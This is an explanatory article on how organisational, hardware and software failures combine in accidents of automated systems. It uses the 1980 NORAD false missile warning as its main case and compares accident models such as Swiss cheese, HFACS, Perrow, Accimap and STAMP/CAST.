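# How organisational, hardware and software failures combine in catastrophic accidents of automated systems

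## The three kinds of cause and how they meet in one accident

In automated systems such as airliners, power stations and missile warning networks, machines sense and act while people supervise. When one of these systems causes a disaster, investigators tend to find three kinds of cause: decisions inside a company or public body, a physical part that broke, and software that behaved unsafely. Accident analysis draws on engineering, psychology and sociology to establish these causes and explain how they combined.

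The false missile warning of 3 June 1980 at the US air defence command is a useful example because all three kinds of cause were present and the official records are detailed enough to tell them apart. Nobody was hurt, so it was strictly a near miss.

### The false warning of 3 June 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, collected satellite and radar data in a complex under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which was in charge of the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland.

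At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation. The display then cleared and the crews shut down their engines.

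The false readings soon resumed. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false reading. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon 220, all shown as having already landed. The duty officer there called a conference of the command posts and then a more senior one. Under standing procedure, the second conference led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The officers ended the conference thirty-two minutes after the first false reading, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

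Investigators traced the false numbers to a communications multiplexer, a minicomputer at NORAD that formatted the results of the analysis as messages for the other posts. A failed integrated circuit in the multiplexer was writing the digit 2 at random into fields that should have held zeros. The part cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers on the episode.

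A stray 2 would have been a nuisance in most messages, but it was dangerous in the ones NORAD was sending. NORAD transmitted filler messages around the clock to make sure its lines to the other posts stayed open. These messages used the same circuits and format as a real warning, with zeros in the space for the number of attacking missiles, so changing a zero to a 2 turned a filler message into an attack warning.

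Software should have caught the error but did not. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed procedural errors and "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages". NORAD's staff could not see the error either. Their own screen got its data by another route and never showed the error, and they had no display of what they were sending to everyone else.

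If any one of these conditions had been absent, there would probably have been no false alarm. With a working chip, the filler messages would have carried zeros and nobody would have looked at them. If the filler had reported only the state of the line, as NORAD's did afterwards, the faulty chip would have garbled a status message and a technician would have replaced the chip. A program that compared outgoing messages with incoming data would have held back the false warning.

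A program can include a check and still miss an error. After 3 June, NORAD added a check to recognise a repeat of the error, but when the error recurred on 6 June, the new program failed to stop it and SAC's crews started their engines again. The later repairs included a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using simplified arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. This detects the corruption only if the sender computes the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part, because otherwise the remainder matches the corrupted message.

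The organisational contribution is the easiest to overstate. Two organisational choices are clearly linked to the event. NORAD used attack-format messages on live lines, which was a choice about procedure as much as programming. SAC had a standing instruction to alert the bomber force upon any indication of attack, without first comparing NORAD's feed with the data SAC received directly from some of the sensors. Hart and Goldwater also disliked how the Air Force had split the management of missile warning among four commands, but they found no evidence that the split had contributed. GAO likewise found no link between the event and the rules for buying computers.

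Later summaries combine the causes of separate false alarms. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Comptroller General Bowsher (1985) attributed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 to the chip and to "lax test procedures". The test procedures relate to the earlier false alarm, on 9 November 1979, when simulated attack data got into the live system.

### What the terms mean

A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent, such as deaths in an air crash. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions, such as a screen in a bomber headquarters showing an attack when there is none.

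The June warning was a hazard that caused no loss, and people disagree about how close it came to causing one. Hart and Goldwater held that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war, since trained people judged the data at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive sets out, thinks this view is too reassuring. He argues that officers might have launched the bombers if the same numbers had appeared during a crisis with Moscow or alongside a Soviet missile test. Sagan's approach is more useful for thinking about hazards, because an analyst has to consider the unfavourable conditions that happened to be absent.

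A *hardware failure* occurs when a physical part stops working as designed because of wear, damage, radiation or a manufacturing fault, such as when a pump's bearing seizes. A *software malfunction* is unsafe behaviour by software, whether the program departs from its specification or follows a wrong one. For example, if the specification for a hospital drug pump gives the wrong dose, a program that delivers exactly that dose is malfunctioning.

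*Organisational failure* covers decisions, incentives, habits or reporting lines in a company, regulator or military command that create a hazard or leave it in place. Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD officials had recommended a separate computer for running tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. A new off-site test facility was funded after the false alarm, and GAO put its cost at $16 million.

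A *latent condition* is a weakness, such as NORAD's filler format, that is created long before an accident and does no harm until other events combine with it. A *common cause* is one condition that makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Bowsher told Congress that in the late 1970s a cut in commercial power shut down the warning system at Cheyenne Mountain, usually for five or six minutes, until the secondary supply came on. Such a cut would also disable a standby computer on the same supply.

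Hardware and software fail in different senses of the word. Johnson, in *Sources of Failure*, a handbook chapter on incident reporting, describes the "bathtub" curve that engineers draw for physical components. The chance of failure is fairly high when a component is new, drops and stays low through its useful life, then climbs as it wears out. Software does not follow this curve, because the same instructions on the same inputs should give the same result however old the program is, and a bug that a programmer has really removed does not come back. A program that does harm was therefore already capable of it when someone wrote or last changed the program, and only the input or surroundings have changed since.

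Replacing a worn circuit with a new one of the same type solves the problem, but a fresh copy of a faulty program contains the same fault. A backup computer that runs the same program on the same inputs will therefore make the same mistake at the same moment. After 6 June, NORAD moved to a backup whose hardware and software were, according to the Department of Defense, completely different from those of the system at fault.

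In practice, hardware and software failures can be hard to tell apart. Programs run on physical machines that occasionally malfunction, and Johnson warns that engineers struggle to distinguish an intermittent hardware fault from a bug that only a rare combination of inputs triggers. Even in the famous NORAD case, the chip's role is slightly uncertain. The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) noted that the command had been running the same computer configuration in three false alarms, the first a six-second flicker on 28 May, and concluded that a bad chip was responsible. An analysis by the contractor Ford Aerospace agreed.

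But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again under test, according to the National Security Archive. The chip remains the probable cause, although random 2s do not explain two of the false counts, 9,000 on 28 May and 6 on 6 June, which contain no 2.

### Why investigators turned to combinations

*What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?* (Shaba, 2015) describes how accident investigators used to concentrate on the trigger, either a piece of equipment or a person at the front line. This approach was attractive because an organisation can replace a part or retrain an operator within weeks. But these fixes leave in place whatever made the trigger dangerous. If NORAD had replaced its faulty chip but kept the old filler messages, the system would have been as vulnerable as it was the month before.

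The sociologist Barry Turner offered an influential alternative in 1978 with his theory of man-made disasters. According to Shaba's summary, Turner argued that disasters rarely have a single cause, and that the conditions for them build up over an incubation period, which can last years, as separate problems accumulate. People miss most of these problems and underestimate others. When investigators look back over such a period, they repeatedly find problems such as missed warnings, important facts lost among unimportant ones, and a belief that a disaster will not happen here.

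NORAD spokesmen told Senators Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, and nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980. On 28 May, SAC's screen briefly showed 2,020 missiles. Staff recognised an anomaly and NORAD began a technical investigation, but six days later it was still sending filler messages in the same format as attack warnings.

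The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its usual vocabulary. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, divides human contributions to accidents in two. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots and control-room crews. Latent failures are decisions whose damage lies dormant, perhaps for years, until a local event sets it free; they come mostly from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. He compares them to pathogens resident in a body, which cause disease only in combination with something else. Each factor in an accident is, in his phrase, "necessary but singly insufficient". (Reason's latent failures are human decisions and actions. The term latent condition is wider and takes in a flaw in a program or a machine.)

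One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Someone had failed to shut the doors, but the crew was also short-handed and overworked, managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule at Dover, and an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had left the ship nose-down. The official inquiry concluded that the people on the spot had inherited a defective system.

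Reason explains that combinations of failures came to matter so much because engineers had made many dangerous technologies largely proof against any single failure, whether of a person or a component. The accidents that still get through these defences are, almost by definition, ones in which several things went wrong together. Layers of automatic protection also make a system harder for its operators to understand.

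Reason also cited figures, though they support his argument less strongly than he thought. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes, of which 52% were human performance problems, 33% design deficiencies and 7% manufacturing deficiencies. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That figure matches a single subcategory, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems (16% of 52% is about 8%). Including lack of knowledge and miscommunication raises the share to about 21%. The operators' share therefore depends on whether an untrained operator's mistake is attributed to the operator or to the training department, but on either count most of the causes did not originate with operators.

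A more serious difficulty is hindsight. Large organisations typically have tight budgets and unclear reporting lines, and after a disaster these all look like causes. Reason conceded that the pathogen metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if investigators could find latent failures only in retrospect. Johnson similarly criticises investigators who infer a poor safety culture from the fact that a company had an accident. Investigators should count an organisational weakness as a cause only if there is evidence of how it contributed to the event. There was no such evidence for the split command at NORAD.

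### The order of the analyst's work

The analyst begins by choosing a causal model, an account of which kinds of cause produce accidents and how they connect. STAMP and Accimap are two in current use. People who skip this step still use a model, but without stating it. For example, an engineer who assumes that accidents start with broken parts will examine only NORAD's faulty chip.

The analyst next establishes the facts about the hardware, the software and the organisation, each on its own evidence, before linking them. The analyst then tests the *ability to intervene*, the operators' real capacity to notice, understand and stop unsafe automated behaviour in the time available. On 3 June the duty officers had considerable ability to intervene, because the sensor readings on the same boards as the false counts showed nothing, the counts changed in ways that did not fit a real attack, and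 the command posts were seeing different numbers. By contrast, the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in 2018 and 2019, could not save their aircraft.

Investigators should connect the causes only after that, explaining for each link how one condition made another dangerous and what would have happened without it. They can then add numbers if the records are good enough. NORAD's hardly were. The figure of "two or three times a year" was an estimate from people who had kept no count, so any probability based on it would look more exact than it is.

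The analyst finishes by checking the result, for instance by trying to reproduce the accident. NORAD did this on 6 June by running its computers in the configuration of 3 June. The error returned, and because the lines to the other command posts were still live, the false missiles also appeared on SAC's screen.

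## Choosing a causal model

In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed in the mountains near Cali, Colombia. The crew had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, and one pilot typed R into the flight management system, a computer that helps navigate the aircraft. On the approach chart R stood for Rozo, but in the computer it selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards high ground. To select Rozo, the pilot needed to type all four letters.

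These facts are undisputed, but they don't settle the cause. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) lists seven possible explanations for the mistake. For example, the captain skipped the usual check with the other pilot, and the computer did not show that the first beacon on its list was not the closest. The airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and no single worldwide standard covered the suppliers of electronic navigation data. Logically, any one of these is enough to explain the wrong turn. Leveson warns that the choice of a single explanation may reflect the investigator more than the crash.

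Choosing a causal model commits the analyst in advance to looking for certain kinds of cause. The oldest well-known model is Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, in which a bad social environment leads to a personal fault, then to an unsafe act or condition, an accident and an injury. It suits simple accidents, such as a fall from a ladder, better than accidents like Cali, where several causes mattered at once. The four models that matter most for automated systems came later and rest on different ideas of what an accident is: a hazard passing through gaps in the defences, a product of the system's structure, the end of a long drift towards unsafe operation under pressure, or a loss of control over how the parts behave.

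### The Swiss cheese model and HFACS

Reason's distinction between active and latent failures became famous through a diagram known as the Swiss cheese model. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, the diagram began as a sketch on a napkin in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes to represent a plant's layers of protection, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later proposed the comparison with cheese.

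In the version that Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote for doctors, each slice of cheese is a defence, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a procedure or a watchful operator. Each hole is a weakness, which comes either from an active failure or from a latent condition. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually follows only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. (Reason had dropped the phrase "latent failure" by then, on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been a mistake.)

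*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes the London Protocol, a hospital procedure built on the model. Investigators secure the records, interview staff and write a chronology. They identify the points where care went wrong and work through a checklist of contributing factors for each one, from the patient and the equipment up to management and the wider institution, before making recommendations. An investigator outside medicine can follow the same order by asking which defences should have stopped the hazard, what hole each one had, and which decision left it there.

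In the Swiss cheese model, hardware is a trigger or a broken defence, software is a defence with a hole in it, and the organisation is the source of latent conditions. At NORAD in June 1980 there were three obvious defences, or slices: the software check on outgoing messages, the staff's ability to see what they were sending, and the duty officers' judgement. The first two had holes, but the third held.

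The filler messages are harder to classify. They were a safeguard and successfully tested the lines, but their format created the danger. An analyst who looks only for gaps in defences could easily miss a hazard created by a defence that is working as intended.

*A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) describes how Besnard and Baxter tried to fit technical failures into the Swiss cheese model more exactly by giving each hole its own chain of fault, error and failure. They applied this to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses between 1985 and 1987, with the programmer, the company and the regulators as the three slices. The programmer overlooked some of the timing requirements (the fault), which meant the code might contain flaws (the error) and made the software less reliable (the failure).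 The company then failed to run all the necessary tests, and the regulators did not inspect the system thoroughly, so flaws survived both stages.

Reason's model did not list the possible holes. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann listed them for aviation in the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues give its four levels as unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, supervisory factors and organisational influences. The usual version divides these levels into 19 categories.

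| HFACS level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts (5) | Decision errors, skill-based errors, perceptual errors, routine violations, exceptional violations |
| Preconditions (7) | Physical environment, technological environment, mental state, physiological state, physical or mental limits, crew coordination, personal readiness |
| Supervision (4) | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations |
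| Organisation (3) | Management of resources, organisational climate, organisational process |

To use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), an analyst reads an accident report and assigns each contributing factor to a category. Preferably, a second person codes the same report separately. The system is most useful once analysts have coded several hundred reports, because they can then count how often each problem occurs. Reinach and Viale later added a level for factors outside the organisation, as *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* notes.

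Qureshi cautions that the categories came from aviation accidents rather than from a theory, and may not transfer easily to other fields. A bigger limitation for automated systems is that hardware and software appear mainly under "technological environment", as a precondition for somebody's unsafe act. No category naturally fits an accident in which a machine does harm and nobody at the front line has made an error.

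The main criticism of the Swiss cheese model is that it assumes defences fail independently and their holes line up partly at random. Leveson makes this criticism and has called the model the domino model in new terminology. Some of the model's users do read it that way. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing at random. If three safeguards each fail independently once in a hundred demands, all three fail together once in a million. If one budget cut can disable all three, they may fail together thousands of times more often. Qureshi reports that Johnson and Botting studied a railway accident at Watford Junction in England and found that the main defences, the speed restriction signs and the junction signals, were not independent.

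Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics have attacked one drawing from 2000 and ignored the others. A 1993 version has a separate arrow straight from management decisions to the defences. Reason added this path after reading reports on disasters that needed no mistake at the front line, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He also accepted that no experiment could refute the model, and said he had never meant it as a scientific model of that kind.

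This defends Reason well but the picture less well, and most people know only the picture. Larouzee and Le Coze themselves cite Perneger's survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model, in which only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes and about half misread the arrow. An analyst can draw a common cause as one condition that opens holes in several slices, but nothing in the picture prompts anyone to look for one.

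### Normal accident theory

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from how a system is put together, and that better defences will not remove them. He developed this argument from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower it and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

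In the control room a light suggested that the valve had shut. Leveson cites the accident as an example of bad feedback: engineers had wired the indicator to show the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position. (Her paper describes a command to open. At Three Mile Island the command was to close.)

Emergency pumps had meanwhile started to force water into the reactor, but the operators cut them back because the gauge they relied on showed plenty of water. It measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. A high level there normally meant that the reactor was full too. But with the relief valve open, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge read high while the core was running dry. About half of the core melted. The release of radiation was small and killed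 nobody at the time.

The accident also had an organisational cause. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wanted to send operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

Perrow took two properties from the case. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of the system can affect one another in unfamiliar or unplanned sequences that people cannot see or cannot understand at the time. The stuck valve and the misleading gauge were an example. *Tight coupling* means that the system has little slack. Trouble in one part quickly affects the next, the process cannot wait, and operators cannot substitute other equipment or materials. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, a failure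 can wait a week while somebody works out what to do.

Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody can understand quickly enough to stop. He called this a normal accident, or system accident, because it follows from the system's structure, not because it happens often. He also thought that no form of management could fully suit such systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled responses under central command. He concluded that the sensible course was to abandon nuclear power.

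Normal accident theory has no investigation procedure. In practice, an analyst lists the failures under Perrow's six headings (design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment) and asks whether any single failure would have done the damage alone. The analyst then asks whether the operators could have foreseen or understood the interaction between the failures, and how much slack they had. Hardware falls under equipment. Software has no heading, so the analyst has to divide it between design and equipment. The organisation appears mostly under design and procedures.

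In the NORAD warning, the interaction between the chip and the filler messages was complex in Perrow's sense, but the coupling was looser because the duty officers had time to check the warning. That time is a large part of why the hazard did not become a loss.

High reliability theorists, who study organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, dispute Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Critics also object that the claim is hard to test. Perrow gave no period within which an accident has to happen, so forty years without one at a plant do not contradict him. There is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so people may be tempted to rate a system as complex after it has had an accident. Perrow's defenders can answer that the theory predicts relative accident rates, not whether a particular plant will have an accident. Of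 two systems run with equal care, the more complex and tightly coupled one should have more accidents from interacting failures. This could in principle be tested if researchers rated the systems before the accidents happened.

The theory is a reason to be cautious about adding safeguards, however well it predicts accidents, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the others. Leveson gives the example of a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software so that one could compensate for errors in the other. All the software problems in flight testing came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

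### Rasmussen's framework and the Accimap

Perrow's two properties describe a plant as it is, but they are less useful for explaining how a company came to run it with closed valves and poor instructions. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen addressed this kind of question in 1997 with his risk management framework.

Qureshi divides the framework into six levels: government; regulators and industry associations; the company; its management; its staff; and the physical work, including the equipment. Decisions should travel down through these levels, and information about what is happening should travel up. If either flow breaks, people at one level make choices without knowing how they combine with choices made elsewhere. A different academic discipline tends to study each level, from law at the top to engineering at the bottom, and Rasmussen thought this was one reason nobody saw the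 whole system.

Rasmussen pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push staff away from bankruptcy, and staff naturally move away from exhausting work. Both movements lead towards the safety boundary, which is usually invisible until someone crosses it. Each step may seem sensible to the person who takes it. On this account, the failures at Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, were connected rather than independent failures that happened to coincide. Cost cutting had already ended refrigeration, delayed maintenance and shrunk the workforce, and Leveson argues that if one error had not set off the leak, another would have.

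Rasmussen and Inge Svedung turned the framework into a diagram, the Accimap, which places each cause at its level and links the causes with arrows. Wong and Pawlicki list ten steps for making one, taken from recent guidelines. The analyst defines the scope, gathers data and adjusts the levels to fit the industry, then draws an "ActorMap" of every person and organisation with a responsibility for safety. The analyst then lays out the flow of events, places the contributing factors at their levels, joins them with arrows, and asks subject experts to review the finished map.

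The inquiry into F-111 maintenance in the Royal Australian Air Force is a good worked example of an Accimap. For more than twenty years, maintenance workers climbed into the aircraft's cramped fuel tanks to reseal leaking seams, breathing and touching toxic chemicals. By early 2000, when the air force suspended the programme, the work had seriously affected the health of more than 400 people. The board of inquiry drew an Accimap with society and government at the top, followed by the air force's values, organisational causes, immediate causes, and outcomes at the bottom. The board started from the damage to health and worked upwards, asking why at each step. It kept a factor only if the accident would probably not have happened without it.

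One path on the map, as Qureshi describes it, starts with government cost cutting. The cuts reduced staff, which left junior engineering officers with too wide a range of duties and senior officers overloaded with outsourcing work. The officers and the sergeants below them communicated less. The sergeants put up with faulty protective equipment and poor ventilation, partly because they thought they should solve problems at their own level. Senior officers knew little about what was happening on the hangar floor.

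Critics complain that analysts draw these links by judgement, and the F-111 map partly supports them. Analysts can test a link by asking what would have happened if the cause had been different. This works well near the bottom of the map. If the protective equipment had worked and people had worn it, fewer of them would have fallen ill. Near the top, the answers become guesswork. The map includes public concern about air crashes on the grounds that it led the air force to put air safety ahead of safety on the ground, but nobody can say with much confidence how the air force would have behaved if the public had been less concerned.

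One defence of Accimaps is that every causal account involves judgement, and an Accimap at least shows each judgement as an arrow that a reader can challenge. This seems right, but only if the analyst writes down the evidence for each arrow.

Leveson raises another objection, which matters more for software. Rasmussen and Svedung concentrated on how organisations operate a system and treated engineering design as an outside input. A wrong requirement written years earlier at another company could therefore appear on the map as a given. The analyst can avoid this by adding the developer as an actor with its own managers and regulator, but has to remember to do so.

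### STAMP and CAST

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built STAMP on the upper levels of Rasmussen's framework and extended the same reasoning to the machinery. She started from a kind of accident that the other models handle badly, in which every part does what its designers specified.

Her example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped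 into the air through the relief valve.

Nothing had broken, and a more reliable computer would have done exactly the same. The program followed a wrong specification, so this was a software malfunction without any failure of a component. (Leveson borrows Perrow's term "system accident" for such cases, although Perrow's own examples usually begin with several things failing.)

The basic unit in STAMP is a *safety constraint*, a condition that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. At the reactor, water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst was flowing in, so the software was required to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. An accident happens when the people and machines that should enforce such constraints fail to do so.

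Enforcement takes place in control loops. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole organisation, issues *control actions* to the process below it and receives *feedback* about the result. It can do its job only under four conditions:

1. It has a goal.
2. It can affect the process.
3. It can find out what state the process is in.
4. It has a model of how the process works.

A thermostat meets all four with a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer, and a built-in assumption that running the boiler warms the room.

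The *process model* is the controller's picture of the thing it controls, and Leveson thinks that most system accidents involve a mismatch between this picture and reality. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed that the valve was shut and the reactor was full of water, and their actions made sense given that belief. A program's process model can also be wrong. Leveson mentions software that raised an aircraft's landing gear because it had no information that the aircraft was on the ground.

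She sorts what can go wrong into three groups. The controller may issue the wrong command because nobody identified the hazard, the control logic is faulty, the process model is wrong, or several controllers conflict with one another. The equipment or people it controls may fail to carry out a correct command. Feedback to the controller may be missing, late or false.

The same scheme applies at every higher level. A regulator sets constraints on a company and gets accident reports back, and the company does the same with its project managers. Leveson draws two such hierarchies, one for developing the system and one for operating it, with links between them. The model therefore treats organisational failure as weak control at a higher level. It also includes hardware failures, but the analyst has to ask why the design, manufacture or maintenance of the part allowed it to fail and do harm.

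Leveson cites an example from the French researcher Jacques Leplat in which hardware and organisational failures combined in one loop. At an iron and steel plant, a signal that told transport workers about the state of the blast furnace stopped working. It stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it. Accidents were frequent where the two departments' work met.

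CAST is the procedure for investigating a past accident in these terms. Wong and Pawlicki divide it into five parts and summarise a case from a radiotherapy clinic in which, again, no equipment had broken.

To *assemble the basic information*, the investigators list the events closest to the accident and the questions they raise. A woman with breast cancer was having her second treatment session. The clinic checked her position with a system that compares the surface of the patient's body with a stored reference. After the first of two beams, a therapist noticed that she was slightly out of position, but by less than the threshold for action. The therapists suspected the board that supported her, found it correctly set, and gave the second beam. One of them saw only afterwards that the system had the wrong reference open.

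Modelling the safety control structure means drawing a diagram of everyone and everything with a role in keeping the treatment safe, with control actions running down and feedback running up. The clinic's diagram needed two parts, one for the healthcare organisation and one for the delivery of radiation.

The investigators analyse each component, starting at the physical level. They ask what each controller did or failed to do, what they believed, and what in their surroundings made that reasonable. The therapists' system had loaded the wrong reference by default and showed the patient as within tolerance. The treatment planner had planned the main treatment and a later extra dose together without giving them the same central point. The department's manager had set no robust procedure for investigating a mismatch in position. The manufacturers had made devices that were only partly compatible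 with one another.

*Identify flaws in the structure as a whole.* The investigators look for problems that affect several components at once. Similar incidents had occurred at other centres in the same organisation, but staff had not widely discussed them.

*Create an improvement programme.* The investigators write recommendations, plan who will carry them out, and arrange to monitor the results over the long term.

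Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn against "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that an accident has a single cause. The order of steps in CAST is meant to prevent this by making investigators look at every level before they write a recommendation.

CAST is thorough, but the main complaint is that modelling a whole control structure takes a lot of work. Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare staff found some of the concepts unfamiliar and the control structure hard to understand and draw, while they found the Accimap fairly intuitive, though slow. Defenders of CAST reply that the effort is worthwhile. In the healthcare comparisons that Wong and Pawlicki cite, CAST found more causal factors than root cause analysis, the usual hospital method. Leveson says that her own STAMP models were more complete than the official reports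 on the same accidents, although she calls that evaluation informal and she is the model's author. A longer list of factors is also not necessarily a better explanation. Investigators can reduce the work by limiting the scope. The radiotherapy team examined only four controllers and still found the problem with sharing information.

Almost any accident can be described as inadequate control, so that description alone does not explain why an accident happened. A CAST finding is informative only when it specifies the constraint, the controller that should have enforced it, and why that controller did not.

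### Which model for which question

Analysts should often use more than one model. For an accident that combines company decisions, a faulty part and unsafe software behaviour, CAST is the best starting point because it covers all three and can count software as a cause even when the software did not fail. An Accimap is a sensible addition if governments and markets contributed heavily to the accident. The Swiss cheese model is still the quickest way to explain to a board of directors why the operator was only part of the problem.

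| Model | The question it suits | What it tends to miss when no component has broken |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese model | Which defences should have stopped this, and what weakened them? | A hazard that arises from parts working as intended, including a safeguard |
| HFACS | Which human and supervisory problems recur across many accidents? | Software that follows a wrong specification, if no person at the front line made an error |
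| Normal accident theory | Is this a system in which failures can combine faster than people can understand them? | The particular requirement that was wrong, and who approved it |
| Rasmussen's framework and Accimap | How did pressure on governments and companies reach the people and equipment? | Design decisions made before operation began, unless the analyst adds the developer |
| STAMP and CAST | Why did the people, programs and organisations in control allow unsafe behaviour? | Influences from anyone the analyst left out of the control structure |

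## Establishing what the hardware and the software did

In February 2003 a worker used an aluminium ladder while cleaning a tank at a clay plant in Gonzales, Texas. The tank's level sensor reacted to the ladder as it would to clay slurry. The controller, which was programmed to open a steam valve once the slurry reached 5.5 feet, opened the valve. Somebody had left a manual valve on the steam line open, and the steam killed the worker. *Software and System Safety* (Hardy, 2012) includes this among several accidents that involved software.

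An analyst needs to know whether each part broke, whether it followed its instructions, and whether those instructions or the data behind them were wrong. At Gonzales, the valve operated as the controller directed, the controller followed its program, and the sensor was probably working. The weak point was the program, which relied on a signal that a ladder could also produce. If an investigator had blamed only a faulty sensor, the plant might have replaced it with another of the same kind, which would have responded to a ladder in the same way.

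### Where the evidence comes from

Recorders are usually the best place to start. An airliner's flight data recorder stores readings from sensors and computers in order of time, so investigators can see which of them went wrong first. But it samples at fixed intervals, so it can miss a short spike, and the readings it stores may be wrong. Fault logs cover even less, because a program logs only the faults its programmers thought to check for.

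Recovered parts may show a crack or a burn, and investigators can sometimes read what remains in a chip's memory. They can then compare the code with its specification to see whether the program did what its designers asked. Investigators have to compare the specification with the actual rocket or patient to find out whether the designers asked for the right thing.

Investigators can run the equipment on a test rig with the recorded inputs and see whether the failure recurs. The test can mislead them if the rig differs from the real system in a way that affects the failure. Hardy describes two small research satellites, STRV 1-C and 1-D, that went into orbit in November 2000. Their software sent a continuous current to relays that needed only a short pulse. The relays overheated, their insulation degraded, and a short circuit disabled the main receiver. Engineers had missed the error in ground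 tests because their test software sent pulses.

The relay burned out because of the software, which followed a specification that did not require pulses. There was no wreckage to examine, but an examination would have found the burnt-out relay, which looks like a hardware failure. A backup receiver did not help because it was behind a trip switch that only a command from the ground could reset, and that command had to arrive through the main receiver.

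### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target with roughly a hundred times the current used for electron treatment, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. The machine had to avoid firing the strong beam when the target and filter were out of its path.

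Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died from them. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent such overdoses. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it carried over from older machines. No public board investigated all six cases. The standard account is Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 paper, which draws on regulators' correspondence and court papers.

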